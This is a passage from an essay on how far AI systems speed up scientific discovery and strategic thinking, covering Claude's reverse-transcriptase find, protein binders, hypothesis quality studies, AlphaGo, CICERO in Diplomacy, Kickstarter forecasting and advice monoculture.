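Some of the ideas have worked. In one recent case, biologists at Anthropic asked Claude to search for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026), about 950 AI agents searched databases containing 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins.

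Programs have searched such databases for years, but a person has to specify in advance which features to look for, so the programs miss features nobody expected. An expert reading the DNA might notice them, but can't read billions of sequences. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, report that Claude found a new family of these enzymes by reading the DNA directly. Claude found a row of repeated units, each about 200 letters long, next to the gene for the enzyme in unusually large viruses that infect bacteria, and identified the row as odd. The researchers traced the behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

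The repeats are active in the living virus, which makes large amounts of RNA from them, in separate pieces, when it infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. This suggests that many different RNAs direct the enzyme, but nobody knows what the system does. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the scientists' role as "only high-level direction", though that included choosing the family of enzymes. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* reports that some people object to naming an AI as the discoverer, because new knowledge comes from many people working together with a growing set of tools.

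This is another new fact on the scale of novelty, but it is different in kind from Swanson's discoveries because the answer was in DNA sequences that nobody had looked at closely, not in any paper. The written record could supply a sense of what is normal, and perhaps of which oddities matter. Biologists first noticed the repeats now called CRISPR in 1987 and took about twenty years to work out that bacteria use them as a defence against viruses. A model trained on that history has some reason to examine an unexplained row of repeats. Nobody has tested whether Claude learned to do so from the CRISPR story, but someone could by training a model on text that leaves the story out.

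Claude has also designed binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target, as many modern drugs do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two outside companies made and tested the designs. Some of the best attached several times more tightly than any earlier published design. Protein engineers have typically needed months to design a binder for one target. Making and testing a binder still takes weeks, whether a person or a model designed it.

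Both cases suited the technology, because the enzyme search ran on existing data and a test of a binder gives a fairly clear number. Robin's suggested treatment for macular degeneration is a harder case. Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that systems like Robin did in hours the reading and analysis that would usually take a team weeks or months. But clinical trials don't run any faster when an AI system proposes the drug.

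### Are the ideas poor or the experiments slow?

Zitnik (2026) emphasises experiments in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, because each biomedical test is slow and expensive and may only partly answer the question. *How AI could slow scientific progress* compares producing more research under these conditions to adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at a toll booth.

Another possible explanation is that the models' hypotheses aren't good enough. Both explanations could be true, because the average wait for a success is the time each test takes multiplied by the average number of tests needed. Suppose a laboratory tests one hypothesis at a time, each test takes three months, and one hypothesis in ten is right. It will wait 30 months, on average, for a success. If one in two were right, it would wait six months. If one in ten were still right but robots cut each test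 to 18 days, the wait would also be about six months.

Slow experiments don't fully explain why AI hasn't sped up discovery more in these fields. An AI whose ideas were right much more often than a scientist's would speed up even a slow laboratory, because it would waste fewer experiments. A growing backlog of untested ideas suggests that AI has made ideas easier to produce, but it doesn't show that they are more likely to be true.

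*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao and colleagues) has the most evidence on the quality of the ideas. More than 5,000 scientists gave usable ratings of hypotheses that 26 models had written from the puzzles in the scientists' own papers. Models that reason before answering produced ideas as varied as the scientists' own, unlike older models. But the models hardly ever proposed that an expected effect was absent. Scientists rarely propose this either, doing so in only 0.8% of papers, but in 90.6% of the cases where they had, none of the models did. This matters because a well-chosen negative result can save a laboratory years of work on an effect that doesn't exist.

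The models were also poor judges. They gave nearly everything a fairly good score, and the correlation between their ratings and the experts' never exceeded 0.35, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When they compared ideas by people and by AI, they rated the AI ideas as more novel. A laboratory with a long backlog can't yet rely on an ordinary chatbot to choose what to test first. A small model trained on the scientists' ratings did noticeably better, but it also learned their preference for hypotheses that were likely to be true over surprising ones.

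Judging which ideas to test is a separate skill from having them. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that the choice should depend on how plausible an idea is, what the test costs and how much uncertainty the result would remove. A dull experiment may be worth running first if its result would rule out a line of later work.

For now, scientists seem to come up with many of their research questions themselves. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic users of ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it to suggest research directions, but they usually supplied the specific question themselves and asked for help improving it. The model's questions may not have been good enough, or scientists may simply enjoy this part of the job.

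The most direct way to separate the explanations would be to give one laboratory equal numbers of hypotheses from people and from AI, without revealing their source, and count how many of each were right. The comparison of drug targets for liver fibrosis was a version of this test. The AI co-scientist did better, but the comparison was far too small to settle the question. In the study where researchers carried out ideas in language technology, the AI ideas lost their early lead, though the model that produced them was from 2024.

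METR's algorithms can be tested with almost no waiting, yet up to August AI had set some records without clearly changing the pace. I take that as a reason to doubt that faster laboratories alone would bring biology a year like the one mathematics has had. Slow experiments are clearly part of the problem, though. The binder designs worked, but getting them tested still took weeks. A drug that an AI proposed in 2025 would not normally have reached patients by now, even if the idea was excellent, so the lack of a surge in new medicines fits either explanation.

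Automation could shorten the wait. King followed the robot Adam with another, Eve, which screened possible drugs and used each round of results to choose the next tests. Many laboratories now work this way. But James Zou, who builds AI research systems at Stanford, told Hall that robots can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also cost more than most scientists can afford.

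### Faster normal science

Even with unlimited experiments, AI might only speed up the kind of science that adds detail to existing theories. Djajadikerta illustrates this worry with cholera in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*. In the mid-nineteenth century, William Farr found that cholera deaths in London fell steadily with height above the Thames. He thought this was because bad air collected in low places, but it was because people there lived closer to the polluted river. An AI trained on Farr's records could have predicted which areas the next outbreak would hit hardest, but it couldn't have come up with the idea of a microbe in the water, because Farr hadn't recorded anything about either.

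That is convincing for a program that sees only Farr's tables. A language model would also have read other work, such as John Snow's 1849 argument that cholera spread through water. A model that knew both theories could have suggested comparing houses with different water suppliers, as Snow later did, though it would have taken the water theory from him. Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch used microscopes and culture dishes to establish that germs cause disease, and reading cannot replace that work.

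Djajadikerta's modern example is GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicted 2.2 million new crystals in 2023. Most were known structures with one element swapped for a similar one. GNoME wasn't a language model, but the survey by Codreanu and colleagues suggests that chatbots may also encourage work close to what is already known. About half of the scientists said AI had encouraged safer projects in their own work, though most also said it had made research in their field broader and more ambitious.

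Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, found a similar split in the scientific literature. Across 41 million papers, scientists who used AI published more and collected more citations, but their work as a whole covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. Djajadikerta thinks AI draws people to subjects that already have plenty of data. Or people in those subjects may have been the first to find AI useful. The study predates the language models of 2026, so most of the AI in it was older and narrower.

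*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that AI changes how far science can reach as well as how fast it goes. A physicist can work out the consequences of a few alternative theories of gravity in a career. An AI could generate whole families of them, compare each one with the data, and propose experiments to distinguish between those that fit. This would be valuable and might turn up something strange. But someone has to define what counts as a theory of gravity before the search begins, so this is exploration in Boden's sense. King, who is more optimistic than most, says progress towards AI that can make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2050 is ahead of schedule. But he thinks people are better at telling important questions from those that are merely easy to answer.

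Djajadikerta's strongest point is that a new framework would be hard to recognise. Research systems tend to score an idea by how well it agrees with existing science, so a new framework would score badly. Human reviewers have the same weakness. Experiments can't always settle the matter either. When Einstein published special relativity, Lorentz's older theory explained the known measurements about as well. Over the following years, physicists came to prefer Einstein's because it led to so much else, including the equivalence of mass and energy, which nobody could have measured in 1905.

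## Can new strategy be learned from accounts of old strategy?

A strategy may stop working once people know about it, because its success depends partly on what other people do, and they can read about it and prepare. A law of nature, by contrast, still works after someone publishes it. Newton's explanation of the planets' orbits didn't change them, so later astronomers could use his law as well as he could.

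### What histories of strategy leave out

Accounts of war, politics and business have most of the gaps that scientific papers have, and others of their own, including some left by secrecy. Until 1974 the British government concealed how thoroughly the Allies had read Germany's coded messages in the Second World War, so most histories written before then leave out one of the main reasons for Allied decisions.

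Some documents are deliberately false. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies invented an army group, using dummy tanks and fake radio traffic, to make Germany expect an invasion near Calais. Historians have since corrected the record on that deception, but the record still contains any deceptions they haven't discovered.

Winners also get more attention. Suppose 100 companies each stake everything on one product and ten succeed. If business books describe those ten and ignore most of the other 90, readers will think the gamble nearly always succeeds. Scientists have a similar problem with unpublished failures, but they can repeat an experiment with one ingredient left out. Nobody can rerun Napoleon's invasion of Russia with better supplies to see how much supplies mattered.

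### A best move that stops being best

A small game shows why a published strategy can lose its value. An army can attack across a bridge or a ford, and the defender has enough troops to guard only one of them. The attacker's chances of success are:

| | Defender guards the bridge | Defender guards the ford |
|---|---|---|
| Attack over the bridge | 20% | 80% |
| Attack over the ford | 60% | 0% |

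Suppose past defenders guarded the bridge half the time and the ford the other half. Attacks over the bridge succeeded 50% of the time and attacks over the ford 30%, so anyone who studied the old battles would choose the bridge. But if a manual recommends the bridge, a defender who has read it will put the troops there, and the attack will succeed only 20% of the time. The ford is now the better choice, because it is unguarded and attacks over it will succeed 60% of the time. If a second edition recommends the ford, defenders will guard that instead, and every attack over it will fail.

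Against a well-read defender, the attacker should choose between the crossings by tossing a coin. The attack then succeeds 40% of the time whichever crossing the defender guards, even if the defender knows about the coin toss. That is lower than the 50% chance of success at the bridge before anyone wrote about it. The attacker can learn the odds from old battles and the coin-toss strategy from a textbook, but can't learn from any book which crossing to use tomorrow.

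Some strategies can keep working even after rivals learn them. A company's rivals may know exactly what it does but lack the factories or staff to copy it.

### Go, with and without human games

The board game Go has none of the other problems, because a game record lists every move, nobody can falsify the result, and there are millions of games. To build AlphaGo, David Silver's team first trained a network on about 30 million positions from games between strong players, until it predicted the player's next move 57% of the time. The program then played against versions of itself, and training made the moves that led to wins more likely. During a match, it also searched ahead through possible continuations.

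In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. Experts first took its 37th move in the second game for a mistake. The part of the program that had learned from human games estimated the chance of a person playing that move at about 1 in 10,000, so a program that only imitated people would almost never have made it. AlphaGo made it because its search, guided by what it had learned from self-play, rated the resulting position highly.

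AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017 and used no human games. It started with random moves, played itself 4.9 million times in three days, and then beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. It also had a better network design, so that score doesn't measure how much the human games had limited the older program. A fairer comparison used the same design for a network trained on human games and a self-taught one. The network trained on human games was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught one played better within a day.

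Human games gave the program a quick start, but continuing to imitate them would have limited it. The self-taught program needed no human games only because it had a perfect simulator. The rules of Go fit on a page, and a computer can play a whole game in seconds and determine the winner. In the debate that Chatterji and colleagues published, Csaszar calls the lack of such a clear signal the main obstacle to teaching strategy to AI. Nobody can write down the rules of a war or a market, partly because the participants keep inventing moves that the rules would have to include.

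### Diplomacy

Even with a perfect simulator, self-play isn't always enough. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private and then all move at once, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can in principle find a strategy that nobody can beat on average. In games with potential allies, it may instead settle on conventions that people don't share. One of their earlier programs was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy but did badly in games with several people.

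Meta's answer, in 2022, was CICERO, which had two main parts. A planner predicted what every player would do and chose CICERO's moves. It had learned through self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from how people behave. A language model, trained on almost 13 million messages from 40,408 online games, then wrote messages to fit the plan, and filters removed any that were nonsensical or strategically poor. Bakhtin and colleagues separated the two parts because a model trained only to imitate those messages would not have learned to outplay the people who wrote them.

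Players in the old games also lied a lot. The team wanted to label each message with the plan behind it, but a player who promised to help France might have been about to attack it. So the team trained the labelling program only on cases where players seemed honest.

CICERO played 40 games anonymously in an online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later analysis credits CICERO's tactics more than its conversation. If that is right, the record of human games mainly taught CICERO how to get along with people, and the planner supplied most of the strategy.

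*DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports that a language model surpassed CICERO after further training on 1.5% as much data. Duffy and colleagues had ordinary language models play the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiations, with no special training. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model. Larger models generally did better, though between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid.

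The models' main weakness was playing too passively. One small model ordered its units to stay put 59% of the time, which fell to 24% after the researchers rewrote its instructions to insist on attacking. With the same instructions, another small model won nine games out of ten instead of three. Every, a company involved in the project, reports that similar advice turned GPT-5 "from a patsy into a formidable contender". The models could evidently play much better than they did by default, but a person had to notice the problem and change the instructions. Beating six copies of a weak model is also little evidence of how they would do against good human players.

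Models can correct some of their own mistakes when they see results. In *LLM Skirmish*, an independent project, five models wrote programs that fought each other in a strategy game and revised them over five rounds. *LLM Skirmish* reports that four of the five had a higher average win rate by the last round, with Claude Opus 4.5 improving the most. These four improved by testing their programs against opponents, which they could not have done with a collection of old games.

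### Nuclear crises

Cases are scarcest for nuclear war. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) describes a simulated crisis between two fictional nuclear powers, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash playing the leaders. The models behaved very differently, and Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, found the results sobering.

Simulated wars can show something about what language models might recommend in a crisis, but not whether the recommendations are good. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so a model has a great deal of theory and fiction to learn from but no real examples. A simulated war also ends the way its designer thinks a real one would.

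### Picking winners in business

In business there are more cases, and some results arrive quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), an earlier study by Csaszar's group, compared language models with entrepreneurs and investors. Evaluators slightly preferred business plans edited by GPT-3.5 over the originals, by 0.14 standard deviations. The model's scores for start-ups correlated with those of expert judges at 0.52. But agreement with experts is useful only if the experts are right, and neither result shows whether the businesses would have succeeded.

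Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) ran a better test in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*. They chose 30 American technology projects that had launched on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter after the models' training data ended and were still raising money. The models compared every pair of projects, once in each order, and predicted which would raise more. The researchers gave the same information to 346 managers and three investors with business degrees, then waited for the results.

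| | Correlation with the real ranking |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 |
| The best of the three investors | 0.45 |
| The managers' combined judgments | 0.19 |

Gemini put about 79% of the pairs in the right order, and the best investor about 60%. The answers didn't exist yet, so nobody could have looked them up. In a second test on 26 other projects, the models' correlations were somewhat lower, but the pattern was similar.

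The models' lead over the managers nearly disappears when both are judged on finding the few big successes, which is mainly what an investor needs to do. The five projects that the managers ranked highest raised 85% as much money as the five that raised the most, about the same as the leading models' picks. The best investor's top five raised only 50% as much. But one project accounted for more than a third of all the money raised, so this measure depends heavily on whether someone ranked it in their top five.

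This is strong evidence that a model can judge new ventures it has never read about, but weaker evidence about strategy, because the models didn't propose any ventures and the projects' backers didn't respond to the forecasts. Csaszar and colleagues accept that Felin's doubts about AI and strategy might still hold where competitors react, or where a business is so unusual that past patterns are little help.

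### Running a company for eight rounds

Making a series of decisions seems harder for models than judging other people's. Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, gave 34 models a simulation that business schools use for teaching. The player runs a battery company that gets about 80% of its revenue from an established technology and 20% from a new one. Over eight rounds, the player divides the research budget between the two. The score combines total profit, total revenue and final sales of the new technology. Allen and McDonald disguised the names so that models couldn't recognise the exercise.

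Several models from early 2025 beat the average score of 249 MBA students, with OpenAI's small o3-mini doing best. But stronger models from later that year, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below the students. These later models made large profits from the old batteries and invested too little in the new ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored below the students, although it was the best forecaster in the Kickstarter test.

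A low score in this simulation doesn't necessarily mean bad strategy. Clayton Christensen, famous for arguing that successful companies fail because they neglect new technologies, helped design it, and the scoring rewards players who avoid that mistake. In a real industry where the new technology failed, the cautious models would have done well. No one has reported how the much stronger models of late 2026 would play, either.

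heise online's *AI as boss* describes another experiment, at the University of Cambridge's business school, in which GPT-4o did better than human decision-makers on many business measures but coped badly with unexpected events. GPT-4o is now an old model, but in both studies the weakness appeared when a company's future stopped resembling its past.

Csaszar and colleagues suggest building "market engines", simulations realistic enough for models to practise in, much as robots practise in simulated rooms before entering real ones. The battery exercise shows how hard that would be. A model that played it a million times would become excellent at applying Christensen's theory of innovation, but the theory might not fit the next industry the model faces.

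### Do models all give the same advice?

If many companies get the same good idea from the same model, the idea may lose its value, as the bridge did. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) gave leading models seven common business dilemmas. The models mostly preferred to make a product distinctive rather than compete as a commodity, to use AI to help workers rather than replace them, and to favour the long term over the short term. Levina (2026) writes that across thousands of simulations, the models chose the same options almost regardless of the company's circumstances.

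Those may be sensible defaults, but a company about to run out of cash should probably care more about the short term, and a good adviser would notice that. The models' advice was also closer to the average of what people write in management articles than to the average of what companies do, since many companies compete on price and replace workers with machines.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can avoid giving the same answer as one another. They asked 16 models, and human volunteers, to do things like name a city. Some players earned a reward for giving the same answer as another player of their own kind, and others for giving a different one.

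| | Two copies of the same model agreed | Two people agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for matching | 72% | 31% |
| Reward for differing | 27% | 4% |

The models often reasoned correctly that they should pick something obscure, but two copies then presumably thought of the same obscure city. Pairing different models helped, as did telling a model to list many possible answers and choose one at random. Even at a high temperature, though, the models were worse than people at choosing different answers. The attacker at the river needs this skill, because any predictable choice there is a bad one.

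Similar choices can do harm even when nobody is fighting. Ballestero and colleagues describe two firms that hire from the same applicants, half of whom would be good at the job. Each firm's AI can read either CVs or cover letters, which are equally informative. If both read the same kind of document, 69% of the people each firm hires will be good. If one reads CVs and the other cover letters, the figure rises to 73%, because the firms no longer make the same mistakes.

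However, people who use AI don't necessarily end up with the same ideas. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied programs submitted to contests on the data-science site Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. The wording of the code became more alike. For example, more contestants started their random-number generators with 42, a programmers' joke from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. But Burtch found no sign that their approaches to the problems had become more alike. Kaggle contestants can see how well their programs score, which gives them a reason to reject a model's first suggestion, while a manager who asks for a five-year plan has to wait much longer to find out how well it works.

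Csaszar doubts that companies will end up with the same strategies because they share a tool. In the debate, he compares AI with the internet in 1995, which was available to many companies, though few saw what Amazon and Google saw in it. His argument is reasonable, but in his example the new strategy came from people who understood the tool rather than from the tool itself.

### Could a model have proposed the iPhone?

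McBride (2026) argues in *Mean Articulation Machines* that language models, as currently designed, will never make scientific or strategic breakthroughs, because they favour whatever their training data repeat most often. The paper also makes the more modest claim that describing breakthroughs in text doesn't mean anyone can find the next one in the text.

McBride's main business example is Apple's first iPhone, released in 2007, which went against five common beliefs about phones. It had a glass screen and ran a version of a desktop operating system, and it had no physical keyboard or stylus, no user-replaceable battery and no support for the fast 3G networks. Even Apple built an early prototype with a keyboard in case the touchscreen failed. McBride thinks a language model asked in 2006 for an innovative phone would have proposed something like a better BlackBerry.

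That may well be true, but it is a thought experiment, like Felin and Holweg's model of 1633. Researchers could test it by training a model only on text from before 2007, which is far more plentiful than text from before 1911. They would have to decide how much of the idea already existed, since LG announced a phone with a touchscreen in place of a keypad in December 2006. Apple added 3G to the iPhone in 2008, so at least one of the five unpopular choices was a temporary compromise, and a single success can't show how much each of the others contributed.

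McBride's general argument has held up poorly. The proofs of 2026 are hard to reconcile with McBride's claim that models do well in mathematics mostly by recombining familiar patterns and not by constructing new arguments. Training also doesn't confine a model to the most popular answer, particularly once the model has practised with a verifier.

McBride has a better reply to people who would simply tell a model to reject the conventional wisdom. Thousands of beliefs about phones are widely accepted, nearly all of them are correct, and the instruction doesn't identify the wrong ones. Claude could work through 650 failed ideas in mathematics, but a phone company can't launch 650 phones to find out which beliefs are wrong.

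There is little evidence so far that models produce strategies that are both new and competent. Allen and McDonald cite a 2024 study by Boussioux and colleagues in which judges rated business ideas produced with AI higher in quality than those from a human crowd, but rated the human ideas more novel. McBride knows of no benchmark that tests for a truly new strategy, and the Kickstarter and battery studies didn't test for one either. Move 37 is still the best example of a machine's strategy that experts considered both original and good, and they could be sure it was good because AlphaGo won the game.

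Asking experts to rate business plans for originality wouldn't fully solve the problem. According to McBride, Nokia's analysts listed the missing keyboard among the iPhone's weaknesses, BlackBerry's managers dismissed the phone, and the head of Microsoft laughed at it. A panel of such people in 2006 would probably have rated Apple's plan as highly original but still rejected it.
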